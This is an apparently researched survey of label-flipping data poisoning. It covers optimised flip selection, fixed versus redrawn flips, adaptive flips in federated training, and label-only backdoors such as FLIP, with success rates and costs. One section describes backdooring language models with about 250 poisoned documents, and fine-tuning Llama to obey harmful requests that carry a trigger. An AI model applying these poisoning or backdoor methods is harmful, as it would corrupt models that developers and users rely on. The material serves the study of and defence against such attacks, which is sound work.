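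Mislabelling 10% of the images moves the target by only 1% of its original distance from the source on this measure. Both effects are larger when the classes are dissimilar. A classifier trained with a minority of wrong labels can still classify a clear image correctly, but a generator trained on the same mixture will reproduce the errors.

*Poisoning the Pixels* also found that attacks with triggers worked better between similar classes, although they could still make the model label cars as sky. Overall, the evidence suggests that choosing a target class similar to the original helps the attacker somewhat, but that how much it helps depends on the model and the number of flips.

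### Choosing which examples to flip

The attacker can also choose which individual examples to flip. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) reports that Biggio and colleagues attacked two-class SVMs in 2011 by searching for the training examples whose flipped labels caused the most errors on a separate validation set. Zhang and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues (2012) with turning the search into an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the classifier's loss.

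Paudice and colleagues write the attacker's problem for two classes as follows. Let $u_i$ be 1 if he flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the number of flips he can afford, and let $w(u)$ be the model that the victim would train on the result. He wants

$$\max_{u}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(w(u),(x_j,y_j)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i u_i=p$$

where the sum runs over $n$ correctly labelled validation examples and $\ell$ is the loss. This is a bilevel problem, since every candidate set of flips requires the solution of another problem, the victim's training. Trying every set is impossible. There are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100.

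The greedy search chooses one flip at a time. It flips each remaining label in turn, retrains the model, measures the validation loss and restores the label. It then keeps the flip that raised the loss most and repeats. Choosing 20 flips out of 100 labels takes 1,810 training runs, which is easy for a small linear model. Choosing 2,500 out of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels would take about 122 million runs. The search can also miss pairs of flips that do little harm separately but a lot together.

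One study tested the attack on linear classifiers for tumours, spam, and handwritten 1s and 7s, each trained on 100 examples. With 20 labels flipped, the error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 for tumours, 4.5 for spam and 6.0 for digits. These are worst cases, because the attacker knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. The study didn't compare these results with 20 random flips, so they don't show how much the choice of examples mattered.

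Zhang and colleagues make this comparison for a deep network. Their method, BadLabel, trains one network for 120 epochs instead of retraining repeatedly, and keeps a running score of the plausibility the network assigns to each class for each image. It then selects the images with the lowest score for any class and relabels each with that class. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 after these flips with accuracy after random flips. The final figures are averages over the last ten epochs.

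| Labels flipped | Random, final | BadLabel, final | Random, best epoch | BadLabel, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.6% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 76.8% |
| 40% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 79.9% | 58.8% |
| 60% | 41.4% | 35.7% | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| 80% | 17.2% | 13.4% | 43.0% | 17.8% |

At the end of training, chosen flips lowered the victim's accuracy by 4 to 9 points more than random flips did. The difference was much larger at the best epoch, reaching 21 points with 40% of labels flipped and 30 with 60%. Networks usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so stopping early avoids much of the damage from random flips. With BadLabel, the network fitted the wrong labels first. Zhang and colleagues found that the chosen images lie far from the boundaries between classes and close to each other, which probably makes their wrong labels easy to learn as a group. The best-epoch figures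 are optimistic because they use test accuracy to choose the epoch, which a real developer could not do.

Like BadLabel, Oyen and colleagues argued for flipping clear examples. But they recommended changing the label to the most likely wrong class, while BadLabel uses the least likely one. These results do not settle which new label does more damage. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that when the attacker chooses labels during training, optimised flips do almost as much damage as an attacker who can send manipulated gradients.

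### Does the number of flips matter, or their share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that backdooring a language model took a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, even when a larger training set made them a smaller share of the data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a successful attack would make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

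With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The experiments tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the number required could have roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models without showing up in the results. Even that increase would be small compared with the growth in clean text.

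The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack. However, most of the added examples were harmless instructions, which gave the model no reason to refuse a request with the trigger. The model was always trained to refuse as many harmful requests as there were poisoned examples.

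Unlike in label flipping, the attacker here writes the text and puts the trigger in it. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so nearly all the examples that do still teach the attacker's behaviour, however much clean text the developer adds. In triggerless flipping, each additional correctly labelled dog weakens the effect of the dogs labelled "cat". The table shows what theory predicts for 500 relabelled dogs as the training set grows. The last column shows the prediction if the attacker also added a trigger to those 500 images, as in a dirty-label backdoor.

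| Dogs in training set | Share labelled "cat" | Clear dogs, ideal learner | Test dogs called "cat" by a memorising network | Triggered examples labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | Tied | 50% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 10% | Dog | 10% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 1% | Dog | 1% | 100% |

For triggerless flipping, then, the share of flipped labels should matter more than their number, as long as the added dogs have correct labels. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the annotators, the number of flips grows with the dataset, so more data does not dilute them. An ideal learner would still benefit from more data, because wrong labels would cluster by chance less often, but a memorising network would not. Khan and Abusaqer, Dahme, and Zhang and colleagues all varied the flipped fraction but not the size of the training set, so their experiments can't confirm this.

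*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) makes a more general claim about size. Suppose that the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. The conjecture is that with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If 50 examples are enough to learn what a dog looks like, the limit for a training set of 50,000 is on the order of 1,000, and it doubles if the training set doubles. The tolerable share stays the same, at about one in $n$. The results of Souly and colleagues do not contradict this, since the conjecture gives an upper limit for the best possible defence and ordinary training can fail much sooner.

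The limit also applies to one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it can overestimate how much an attack lowers overall accuracy. Changing the predictions for two dogs may require different sets of flips, and an attacker with a limited number of flips cannot always make both sets. An attack on a whole class is therefore likely to need more flips than the limit for a single dog suggests.

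Label-only backdoors such as FLIP fit neither pattern neatly, because no training image contains the trigger.

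## Does it matter whether flips are fixed or redrawn during training?

Whether flips are fixed or redrawn probably matters a great deal when training makes many passes over the data, and hardly at all when it makes only one. A network trained on the same wrong label a hundred times can memorise it. If the experimenter redraws the flips on every pass, each example has its correct label most of the time, and the network is much less likely to memorise the wrong one. Two experiments that both report "10% flipped" can therefore simulate attacks of very different strength. Adaptive flips need separate treatment, because the attacker picks them to do as much harm as possible to the current model.

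### Three training loops

The three kinds of flip differ in where the flipping code goes. Here `toss(p)` is true with probability $p$, and the target class is "cat".

```
# fixed flips: toss the coins once, before training
wrong = toss(p) for every non-cat in the training set
for each epoch:
    for each batch:
        train_step(images, labels with "cat" where wrong)

# redrawn flips: toss new coins for every batch
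for each epoch:
    for each batch:
        wrong = toss(p) for every non-cat in the batch
        train_step(images, labels with "cat" where wrong)

# adaptive flips: look at the current model first
for each epoch:
    for each batch:
        new_labels = choose(model, images, labels, budget)
        train_step(images, new_labels)
```

Fixed flips simulate most of the attackers described earlier, and adaptive flips simulate a federated participant who sees the current model each round. Redrawn flips are harder to match with a real attacker. They could come from a tampered training tool, or from an annotator model that relabels the data every epoch and sometimes gives different labels. But an attacker who can interfere with every batch would usually do better to flip the same examples each time, or to choose them adaptively, than to redraw them at random.

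An experimenter can also redraw flips by accident. If the function that loads each image also flips its label, and the random draw isn't tied to that image, every epoch gets new flips. Rounding can also lower the flip rate. If an experimenter flips 10% of the non-cats in each batch, rounded down, a typical batch of 64 has 5 of its 57 non-cat labels flipped, or 8.8%, and a batch of eight has none.

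In research on learning from bad annotations, "label noise" normally means fixed flips, but in optimisation theory it often means redrawn ones. *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023), for example, defines it as drawing a new noisy label each time training uses an example. A theorem that label noise helps a model therefore may not apply to a dataset with fixed wrong labels.

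### What redrawn flips teach on average

Write $s_j$ for the model's probability for class $j$, to keep it apart from the flip probability $p$. With recorded label $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class $j$ is $s_j-\mathbf 1[j=y]$, as before. If each visit replaces the true label $y$ with the target $t$ with probability $p$, the average gradient is

$$(1-p)\big(s_j-\mathbf 1[j=y]\big)+p\big(s_j-\mathbf 1[j=t]\big)=s_j-\big((1-p)\,\mathbf 1[j=y]+p\,\mathbf 1[j=t]\big)$$

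This is exactly the gradient for a soft label, which spreads its weight over several classes. With $p=10\%$, a dog's soft label is 90% dog and 10% cat. The average loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the soft label, so a model that fits perfectly ranks the true class first as long as $p<50\%$.

That holds for clear images, but under the earlier rule for flips from all classes toward one, the classifier still assigns images with a margin below 0.11 to the target class at $p=10\%$. Redrawing doesn't remove this bias, because the average label still gives the target extra probability.

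The average leaves out the fluctuation around it. Suppose the model already gives the dog its ideal cat probability of 0.1. On nine visits in ten the label is "dog" and training pushes the cat score down by 0.1. On the tenth it is "cat" and the push is up by 0.9. These cancel over many visits, but no single push is zero, so the parameters keep moving. Nor can the loss vanish. Its lowest possible average is

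$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx0.33$$

With fixed flips, a network that memorises every label can bring the training loss close to zero.

The fluctuation seems to matter in practice. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, compared redrawn labels with the matching soft labels on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Although the expected gradients were equal, the redrawn labels improved accuracy over ordinary training, while the soft labels left it nearly unchanged. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, also warn that flipping and label smoothing (a common kind of soft label) agree in expectation but do not necessarily train a network the same way.

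### One visit or a hundred

If training visits each example only once, it makes no difference whether flips are fixed or redrawn. In both cases, each non-cat independently gets a wrong label with probability $p$, and the model uses that label once. The labels therefore have the same distribution, and so do the trained models. If the fixed version flips an exact number of labels instead of flipping each one independently, the distributions are very close but not identical.

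From the second epoch on, a fixed flip recurs every time, while a redrawn one recurs with probability $p$. With redrawn flips at $p=10\%$, the chance that an image's label has been wrong in most epochs is 2.8% after three epochs and 0.09% after nine. The three-epoch figure equals the chance that colluders win a vote among three crowd workers when 10% of all workers collude. Redrawing therefore works against the attacker, because almost every image ends up having its true label in most epochs.

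The next table follows the 45,000 non-cats in CIFAR-10 through 100 epochs with $p=10\%$.

| | Fixed flips | Redrawn flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in an average epoch | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Wrong labels used in all of training | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| Images with a wrong label at least once | 4,500 | All but about one |
| Images with a wrong label on most visits | 4,500 | None |
| Wrong visits per image | 0 or 100 | About 10, usually between 4 and 16 |

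A log of the share of wrong labels in each batch would look the same whether flips are fixed or redrawn. With redrawn flips, though, a typical image appears with its correct label about 90 times during training. Even the images mislabeled most often, about 90 of the 45,000, have a wrong label only 20 times or slightly more.

### How networks memorise fixed flips

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked the memorisation of fixed flips epoch by epoch. They replaced a fraction of all the training labels with random wrong digits and trained a multilayer perceptron on MNIST for 200 epochs, with ten runs for each fraction.

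| Labels flipped | Best test accuracy | Average epoch of best accuracy | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels memorised at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 96.2% |

The network learned to recognise the digits before it memorised the wrong labels. At epoch 5, with 20% of labels flipped, it still predicted the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled training images. It had memorised 10% of the wrong labels by epoch 11, 50% by epoch 18 and 90% by epoch 44. Most of the harm in the final column therefore came from repeated training on the same wrong labels. Redrawn flips would have given the network no fixed wrong labels to memorise. An experiment that stopped after five epochs would probably find little difference between fixed and redrawn flips.

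Larger networks behave much the same way. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random flips approached 100% accuracy on the labels it was given, while its accuracy on clean test images fell.

However, the delay before memorisation depends on which labels are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues chose which labels to flip, the network fitted the wrong labels first. In *NoiseBench* (2024), which tests models that find names in text, models memorised simulated errors after the usual delay but began to memorise real annotators' errors immediately. The task and optimiser also matter. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic with remainders memorised noisy labels before they fitted the clean ones. An attacker's fixed flips could therefore do damage sooner than experiments with random flips suggest.

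Flipping labels toward a particular class can also bias a network before it memorises individual wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes tested this by relabelling some examples of each digit as the next digit. For any one digit, this is an attack from one source class to one target class. With 40% of each class relabelled, the network classified about 19% of the training images as the next digit after one epoch, whether or not those images had wrong labels. The figure was 3.6% with 30% relabelled, and 0.6% with 40% of labels flipped at random.

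Fixed and redrawn flips are practically the same during that first epoch, so redrawing would not have prevented this early bias. An ideal learner would classify clear digits correctly at a 40% flip rate, but the true label leads by only 60 to 40, and a network that has barely begun training can easily favor the flipped label. It is an open question whether the bias would fade over later epochs if the flips kept changing.

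### Why redrawn flips can help the model

Xie and colleagues redrew labels to improve the classifier. Their method, DisturbLabel, selects each example in a batch with probability $\alpha$ and gives it a label drawn at random from all the classes. Some examples draw their own label again, so with ten classes, $\alpha=20\%$ makes an average of 18% of the labels in each batch wrong.

On MNIST this lowered the test error of a small convolutional network, LeNet, from 0.86% to 0.66%. The gain was larger with only 600 training images, where the error fell from 10.92% to 6.38%. On CIFAR-10, with $\alpha=10\%$ and no image augmentation, the error fell from 22.50% to 20.26%. At $\alpha=50\%$ the network learned more slowly and was less accurate than at lower rates.

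Xie and colleagues compare redrawing the flips for every batch to averaging many networks, each trained on a dataset with different wrong labels. Each batch in effect comes from a new noisy dataset, so the errors in any one dataset have little influence on the result.

Huang and colleagues explain this more precisely for a simplified case. Each artificial input has one part that indicates its class and another that is random and unique to that input. A network can fit the training labels by learning the part that indicates the class, which also works on new inputs, or by memorising the random parts, which doesn't. They prove that when the part that indicates the class is weak, ordinary training fits the training labels perfectly but misclassifies at least 24% of new inputs. If each training step flips a small share of the labels at random, the error on new inputs becomes close to zero.

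A short calculation shows why memorisation stalls. Let $m$ be the margin by which a two-class model favours the true label. A correct label pushes the margin up with strength $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the model becomes confident, and a flipped label pushes it down with strength $\sigma(m)$, which grows. They balance on average when

$$(1-p)\,\sigma(-m)=p\,\sigma(m),\qquad m=\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

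or about 2.2 at $p=10\%$. Past that point, the occasional flip undoes more than the correct labels add, so the network cannot keep fitting an example ever more tightly. The shared part suffers less, because it receives pushes from every example at once and the flips largely cancel.

Huang and colleagues also trained a VGG-16, a larger image network, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with added visual noise. Flipping 20% of the labels afresh at each iteration gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training at every noise level. In all these experiments, the flips suppressed memorisation of irrelevant detail in the images. The experiments compared flipped labels only with correct ones, so they do not measure how much better redrawn flips are than fixed ones.

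Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) reached a similar conclusion by studying the shape of the loss. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, they proved that training with redrawn label noise behaves as if the loss contained an extra penalty on sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss a lot. The penalty depends on the step size, the batch size and the strength of the noise. Models at flat minima are often, but not always, more accurate on new data.

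Would flips toward a single class help in the same way? *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), an earlier analysis of the same effect, assumes that the noise added to the label averages zero. Flips toward "cat" do not average zero, but we can split each redrawn label into two parts,

$$\tilde y=\underbrace{(1-p)\,e_y+p\,e_t}_{\text{soft label}}+Z$$

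where $e_k$ is the label vector with a 1 for class $k$ and $Z$ is the remainder, which does average zero. The soft label carries the bias toward cats, and $Z$ resembles the noise in the theory. At $p=10\%$, the soft label changes the ideal prediction only for images with a small margin, so redrawn flips toward "cat" might even raise overall accuracy slightly while they shift some borderline images into that class. This is an extrapolation, since the theory concerns a different loss and no one seems to have checked it for this attack.

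The benefit has limits. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) warns that too much injected noise can slow training severely or stop it from converging. According to *Regularization in network optimization via trimmed stochastic gradient descent with noisy label* (2020), random labels can also create outliers with extreme losses that damage the model. For example, if a network gives a dog a cat probability of 0.0001, a "cat" label produces a loss of 9.2, compared with nearly zero for the correct label.

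### An experiment that would decide it

A search of the literature found no experiment that compares fixed and redrawn flips toward one class, although one may well exist. The closest evidence is an indirect comparison between two studies that flipped MNIST labels at random. Xie and colleagues redrew the flips during training and report that LeNet stayed below 2% test error at $\alpha=90\%$, where an average of 81% of the labels were wrong at each visit. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a perceptron with 80% of the labels wrong and fixed. Its error was 80% at the end of training and 13.7% at its best epoch. The networks and training schedules differ, and a convolutional network may resist memorisation better. But both networks had errors of 1.5% or less when trained on correct labels, so the choice of network is unlikely to explain the whole gap. An ideal learner tolerates random flips among ten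 classes up to 90%, and the network with redrawn flips came much closer to that limit.

A direct test would train the same network on CIFAR-10 with labels from the other nine classes flipped to "cat", once with fixed flips and once with redrawn ones. Both versions should flip each non-cat label independently with the same probability $p$, and use the same initial parameters and order of images. Training should run for a fixed number of epochs, long enough for the network to memorise the fixed flips. The first epoch's labels have the same distribution in both versions, so the results after that epoch should agree on average over several seeds. A clear gap there would indicate a bug.

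The main measure would be the share of test images from other classes that the model classifies as cats, compared with the clean model's rate. The theoretical predictions below assume that the network memorises fixed flips and reproduces their frequency, as Nakkiran and Bansal found, and that it behaves like an ideal learner when flips are redrawn.

| Flip probability, non-cats | Fixed flips: clear non-cats called "cat" | Redrawn flips: clear non-cats called "cat" | Redrawn flips: margin below which an image changes class |
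|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 0.11 |
| 30% | 30% | None | 0.43 |
| 45% | 45% | None | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | All | Every image |

If this is right, fixed flips are the stronger attack below 50% and redrawn flips are stronger above it. The 45% row would be the most informative, because the predictions differ most there and even a small departure from ideal learning would be visible.

Training on a soft label, with weight $1-p$ on the true class and $p$ on "cat", would show how much of any difference between fixed and redrawn flips comes from the labels changing during training. If the results matched those with redrawn flips, only the average label would matter. Keeping each set of flips for ten epochs before redrawing it would show how much repetition a network needs before it starts to memorise the flipped labels. Both schedules also need random-flip controls, since redrawing might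 protect overall accuracy without reducing the bias toward "cat".

If an experiment redraws flips during training and keeps the learning rate constant, the final parameters depend partly on which labels happened to be wrong in the last few batches. Lowering the learning rate toward zero or averaging the results of the last ten epochs can reduce this effect.

### Flips chosen anew at each round

Random redrawing gives up the attacker's main advantage, because it changes which examples are flipped without regard to how much harm each flip does. An adaptive attacker also changes his flips, but uses the current model to choose the most harmful ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study this attacker in a system where several workers contribute to each training step and a server averages their gradients.

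In each round the attacker controls the labels of a share $k$ of the examples, which they call his write access, and may flip at most a share $b$ of those. The flipped fraction of the whole batch is therefore at most

$$\rho=k\,b$$

An attacker who has access to 20% of a batch and may flip up to half of those labels can flip up to 10% of the batch's labels. He cannot change images, add examples, or send a false gradient.

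His real goal is a high error at the end of training, but planning every round in advance would be intractable. Instead he solves a smaller problem in each round. Let $g(\tilde y)$ be the gradient that the server will compute from the flipped labels $\tilde y$, and let $\Delta$ be a reference direction. The attacker chooses the labels that minimise the inner product

$$\langle \Delta,\,g(\tilde y)\rangle$$

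within his budget. To lower accuracy, he sets $\Delta$ equal to the gradient from the correct labels. A large inner product means that the step still lowers the honest loss, and a negative one means that a small step raises it.

For softmax regression, the best flips are easy to find. The direction $\Delta$ has one row of weights $\Delta_c$ for each class $c$. For every image $x$ that he controls, the attacker computes

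$$a_c(x)=\langle\Delta_c,x\rangle$$

and finds the class $c^*$ with the highest value. This is the class whose score honest training would lower most on images like $x$, so labelling $x$ with it pushes the other way. The gain from the flip is

$$\Gamma(x)=a_{c^*}(x)-a_y(x)$$

where $y$ is the true label. He flips the images with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out. Suppose one dog has values of −0.4 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "horse", while another has −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The gains are 0.7 and 0.2, both for "cat", so with a single flip he relabels the first dog.

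El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this greedy rule finds the exact optimum for the round. Because the server averages the gradients, each flip changes the inner product by its own fixed amount, whatever the other labels are. Only the shared budget links the flips, so taking the largest gains first is optimal. The greedy search against SVMs described earlier has no such guarantee, because the model is retrained and the harm from each flip therefore depends on the other flips.

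The theorem covers one round of softmax regression with averaged gradients and a given direction. It doesn't cover a whole training run, where a less harmful flip in one round might allow a more harmful one later. It also doesn't cover deep networks, although the attacker can treat the output of the second-to-last layer as the features $x$ and apply the rule to the last layer.

The experiments tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with softmax regression and a two-layer network, scaling every image to the same length. The models trained for 200 epochs, and the results are averages over six runs. The attack also outperformed random flips on the two-layer network, and accuracy dropped measurably even when the attacker changed only a small share of each batch.

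The random flips may have been a weak control, though. In the published training procedure, each round starts from a clean batch and the attacker then changes its labels, so the random flips were presumably redrawn every round. If redrawn flips do as little harm as DisturbLabel suggests, part of the gap exists because the control was weak. A third version with fixed random flips would show whether an attacker gains more from seeing the model or from repeating the same wrong labels.

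#### Wide access or many flips

The same flipped fraction did not always do the same harm. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that, for a given $\rho$, giving the attacker write access to more of the data was often more damaging than letting it flip more labels within a small share. When the attacker controlled few examples, flipping more of them had little effect.

The likely reason is that an attacker who controls more labels has more high-gain flips to choose from. Suppose a batch has 100 images whose gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker can flip five. The best five have an average gain of about 0.73 if he controls ten of the images and about 0.97 if he controls all 100. An intruder who can alter any label but dares to change only a few may therefore be more dangerous than a crowd worker who flips half of the few labels assigned to him.

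The clearest evidence for this comes from a test with only two classes, the digits 0 and 1, where the attacker has no choice of new label. The effect might be larger with ten classes, since each image could be flipped to any of nine other labels. Rounding may also distort the comparison when the attacker's access and budget are low. If the attack acts on batches of 64, an attacker with 10% access controls six images, and a 10% budget rounds down to zero flips.

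#### Servers that do not use the average

A server can replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. On the two-layer network, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tried the median of the submitted values for each parameter and a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest 10% before averaging. The attack still lowered accuracy under both rules, although its flips were optimal only against a plain average. It did almost as much damage as Little-is-Enough, an attack in which malicious workers send false gradients. Their explanation is that gradients from real images with possible labels look similar to honest ones. With softmax regression and the two-layer network, the attacker's gradients were on average at most 3% longer than honest workers' gradients, so a filter based on length would probably miss them.

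The comparison with Little-is-Enough somewhat favours the label flipper because it matches the share of flipped labels with the share of malicious workers. A label flipper who can change only half of the labels it controls needs to control 20% of the data to flip 10% of all labels, while the gradient attacker controls only 10% of the workers. The trimmed mean removed only 10% from each end but faced attacks on up to 45% of the batch, so the result at high fractions is not surprising.

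#### What an attacker would need for a target class

All of these tests measured the loss of overall accuracy, not whether the model came to favour a chosen class. To steer training toward chosen parameters, the attacker would set $\Delta$ to the difference between those parameters and the current ones. The experiments did not test this version.

An attacker who wanted more predictions of "cat" could train a model on heavily flipped labels, then steer training toward that model's parameters by flipping labels only to "cat". The proof would still hold for each round, since each flip would still contribute separately. It would take an experiment to find out whether the rounds add up to a strong bias toward "cat", and how many flips that would require compared with fixed flips.

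The attacker in these tests also sees everything, including the current parameters and the gradient computed on the whole batch with correct labels. A federated participant receives the parameters but not the other participants' data, and would have to estimate the honest gradient from his own examples. A crowd worker sees neither the parameters nor the other workers' data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker with less knowledge could train a substitute model on the data he controls and choose flips for that model, but they expect this to work less well and do not test it.

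## Can label flips alone plant a trigger?

Label flips can plant a trigger, even one that appears in no training image. Jha and colleagues did this with FLIP for two of the three triggers they tried. Like El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's adaptive attack, FLIP steers training toward a model the attacker chooses, but it fixes all the flips in advance and doesn't need to see the victim's model. Other label-only attacks use a feature already present in some training images as the trigger. The best of them needs far fewer flips, but the attacker's choice of trigger is limited to those features.

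### Why it looks impossible

A label-only attack never trains the model on triggered images, so readers may assume the attacker can't control how the model responds to them.

The assumption fails because the model uses the same parameters for ordinary and triggered images. In softmax regression, adding a trigger $\delta$ to a photograph $x$ changes the target class's score by

$$w_t\cdot(x+\delta)-w_t\cdot x=w_t\cdot\delta$$

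whatever the photograph shows. Compared with a correct label, a flipped one adds $\eta x$ to $w_t$ in a training step, which changes the response to the trigger by $\eta\,x\cdot\delta$. The photograph doesn't have to contain the trigger, as long as it resembles it slightly.

The attacker also wants the model to keep classifying ordinary trucks correctly. Suppose the trigger is a pattern of faint stripes, and the model uses only two features of a photograph: how much it looks like a truck and how striped it is. Ten training trucks all have a truck feature of 1. One has a slatted grille, which gives it a stripe feature of 0.3, and the other nine have no stripes. The attacker relabels the striped truck as a deer. If the model gives all ten a deer probability of 0.1, the flipped label pushes the deer weights by $0.9\times(1,\,0.3)$ and each correct label pushes them by $-0.1\times(1,\,0)$. The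 total is

$$(0.9,\,0.27)-(0.9,\,0)=(0,\,0.27)$$

The truck parts cancel, so an ordinary truck's deer score stays the same, but stripes now raise it.

Jha and colleagues tested the obvious version of this attack, which relabels the trucks whose pixels overlap most with the trigger. With 1,500 flips, the model classified 32.0% of triggered trucks as deer, compared with 23.0% when the trucks to relabel were chosen at random. A deep network builds its own features during training, so pixel overlap is a poor predictor of which flips will make it learn the trigger.

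### How FLIP chooses the flips

Ideally, the attacker would choose the labels that give the best combination of attack success and clean accuracy after training, but, as with the attacks on SVMs, testing each set of labels would require training another model. FLIP instead trains a model with an ordinary backdoor and searches for labels that make training on clean images follow the same path. This idea, called trajectory matching, comes from research on compressing large datasets into small ones.

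The attacker first trains the backdoored models, which Jha and colleagues call experts. For CIFAR-10, he copies all 5,000 training images of trucks, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them "deer" and adds them to the clean training set. The original images keep their "truck" labels, so the copies differ from them only in the trigger and the label. He trains each expert for 20 epochs and saves its parameters about four times per epoch. The victim never receives the experts or the triggered images.

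Next, the attacker gives every clean training image a soft label and adjusts these labels to imitate the experts' training. He picks a saved set of expert parameters $\theta_k$ and takes two separate training steps from it. One step uses a batch of the expert's poisoned data and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch without the triggers, and with the soft labels in place of the recorded ones, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The matching loss is

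$$\mathcal L=\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the end points of the two steps. The denominator is the squared length of the expert's step, and it prevents the large steps early in training from dominating the result. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate cancels. If $g_{\text{expert}}$ is the gradient from the poisoned batch and $g(\tilde y)$ the gradient from clean images with soft labels $\tilde y$, then

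$$\mathcal L=\frac{\|g_{\text{expert}}-g(\tilde y)\|^2}{\|g_{\text{expert}}\|^2}$$

A loss of 0 means the clean images change the model exactly as the triggered ones did, and a loss of 1 means they do no better than leaving the model unchanged.

If the loss were zero at every step, training on the soft labels would reproduce the expert, including its backdoor. But an exact match is unlikely because labels give the attacker limited control. A label determines only how strongly an image pushes each of the ten class scores up or down. These pushes add up to zero, so the attacker can choose nine numbers per image, or 2,304 for a batch of 256. ResNet-32, the network in the main experiments, has about 500,000 parameters. The same labels also have to work at every saved stage of training.

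Finally, the attacker turns the soft labels into flips. FLIP stores each soft label as one number $\ell_{i,c}$ per class, which the softmax function converts to a probability. The score of image $i$ with true class $y_i$ is

$$s_i=\max_{c\ne y_i}\ell_{i,c}-\ell_{i,y_i}$$

A truck image with 2.0 for "deer", 1.2 for "truck" and less for everything else scores 0.8. The attacker flips the $m$ images with the highest scores, each to the wrong class with the highest value for that image, and restores the correct labels on all the others. Rounding discards most of the detail in the soft labels, but the ranking is useful. Flipping random images or those with the lowest scores gave a much weaker attack.

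In Jha and colleagues' experiments, training one expert took about ten minutes and computing a set of labels took about 40, so the whole attack could take less than an hour on one graphics processor. They normally used 50 experts, but a single expert still gave 98.0% attack success with 1,000 flips. The expert does need some training. Matching the gradients of untrained networks gave only 12.1% success, while one epoch of expert training raised this to 85.0%.

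### Which triggers work

The main experiments use trucks as the source class and deer as the target. The sinusoidal trigger is a faint wave across the whole image, the patch trigger places a small black-and-white square in each corner, and the pixel trigger changes the colour of three pixels. Each table entry gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets, averaged over ten victim models.

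| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Sinusoidal | Four corner patches | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% (92.38%) | 0.0% (92.52%) | 0.0% (92.57%) |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% (92.26%) | 28.4% (92.37%) | 3.3% (92.24%) |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% (92.09%) | 95.3% (92.03%) | 6.0% (91.67%) |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% (91.73%) | 99.6% (91.59%) | 10.8% (91.24%) |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% (90.68%) | 99.5% (90.80%) | 21.2% (90.00%) |
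| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% (89.87%) | 99.9% (89.91%) | 29.9% (88.92%) |

By these figures, 1,000 flips lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points for the sinusoidal trigger, slightly less than the 1.8 in the paper's abstract. The patch trigger gives the clearest evidence of a real backdoor. Even if all 300 flips were applied to trucks, only 6% of the training trucks would be mislabeled, yet the model classified 95.3% of triggered trucks as deer.

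Random flips from truck to deer gave very different results. The table shows attack success on trucks with the sinusoidal trigger.

| Random trucks relabelled "deer" | Share of training trucks | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 7.7% | 91.71% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 16.2% | 90.95% |
| 1,500 | 30% | 23.0% | 90.04% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 42.9% | 87.64% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 94.9% | 82.97% |

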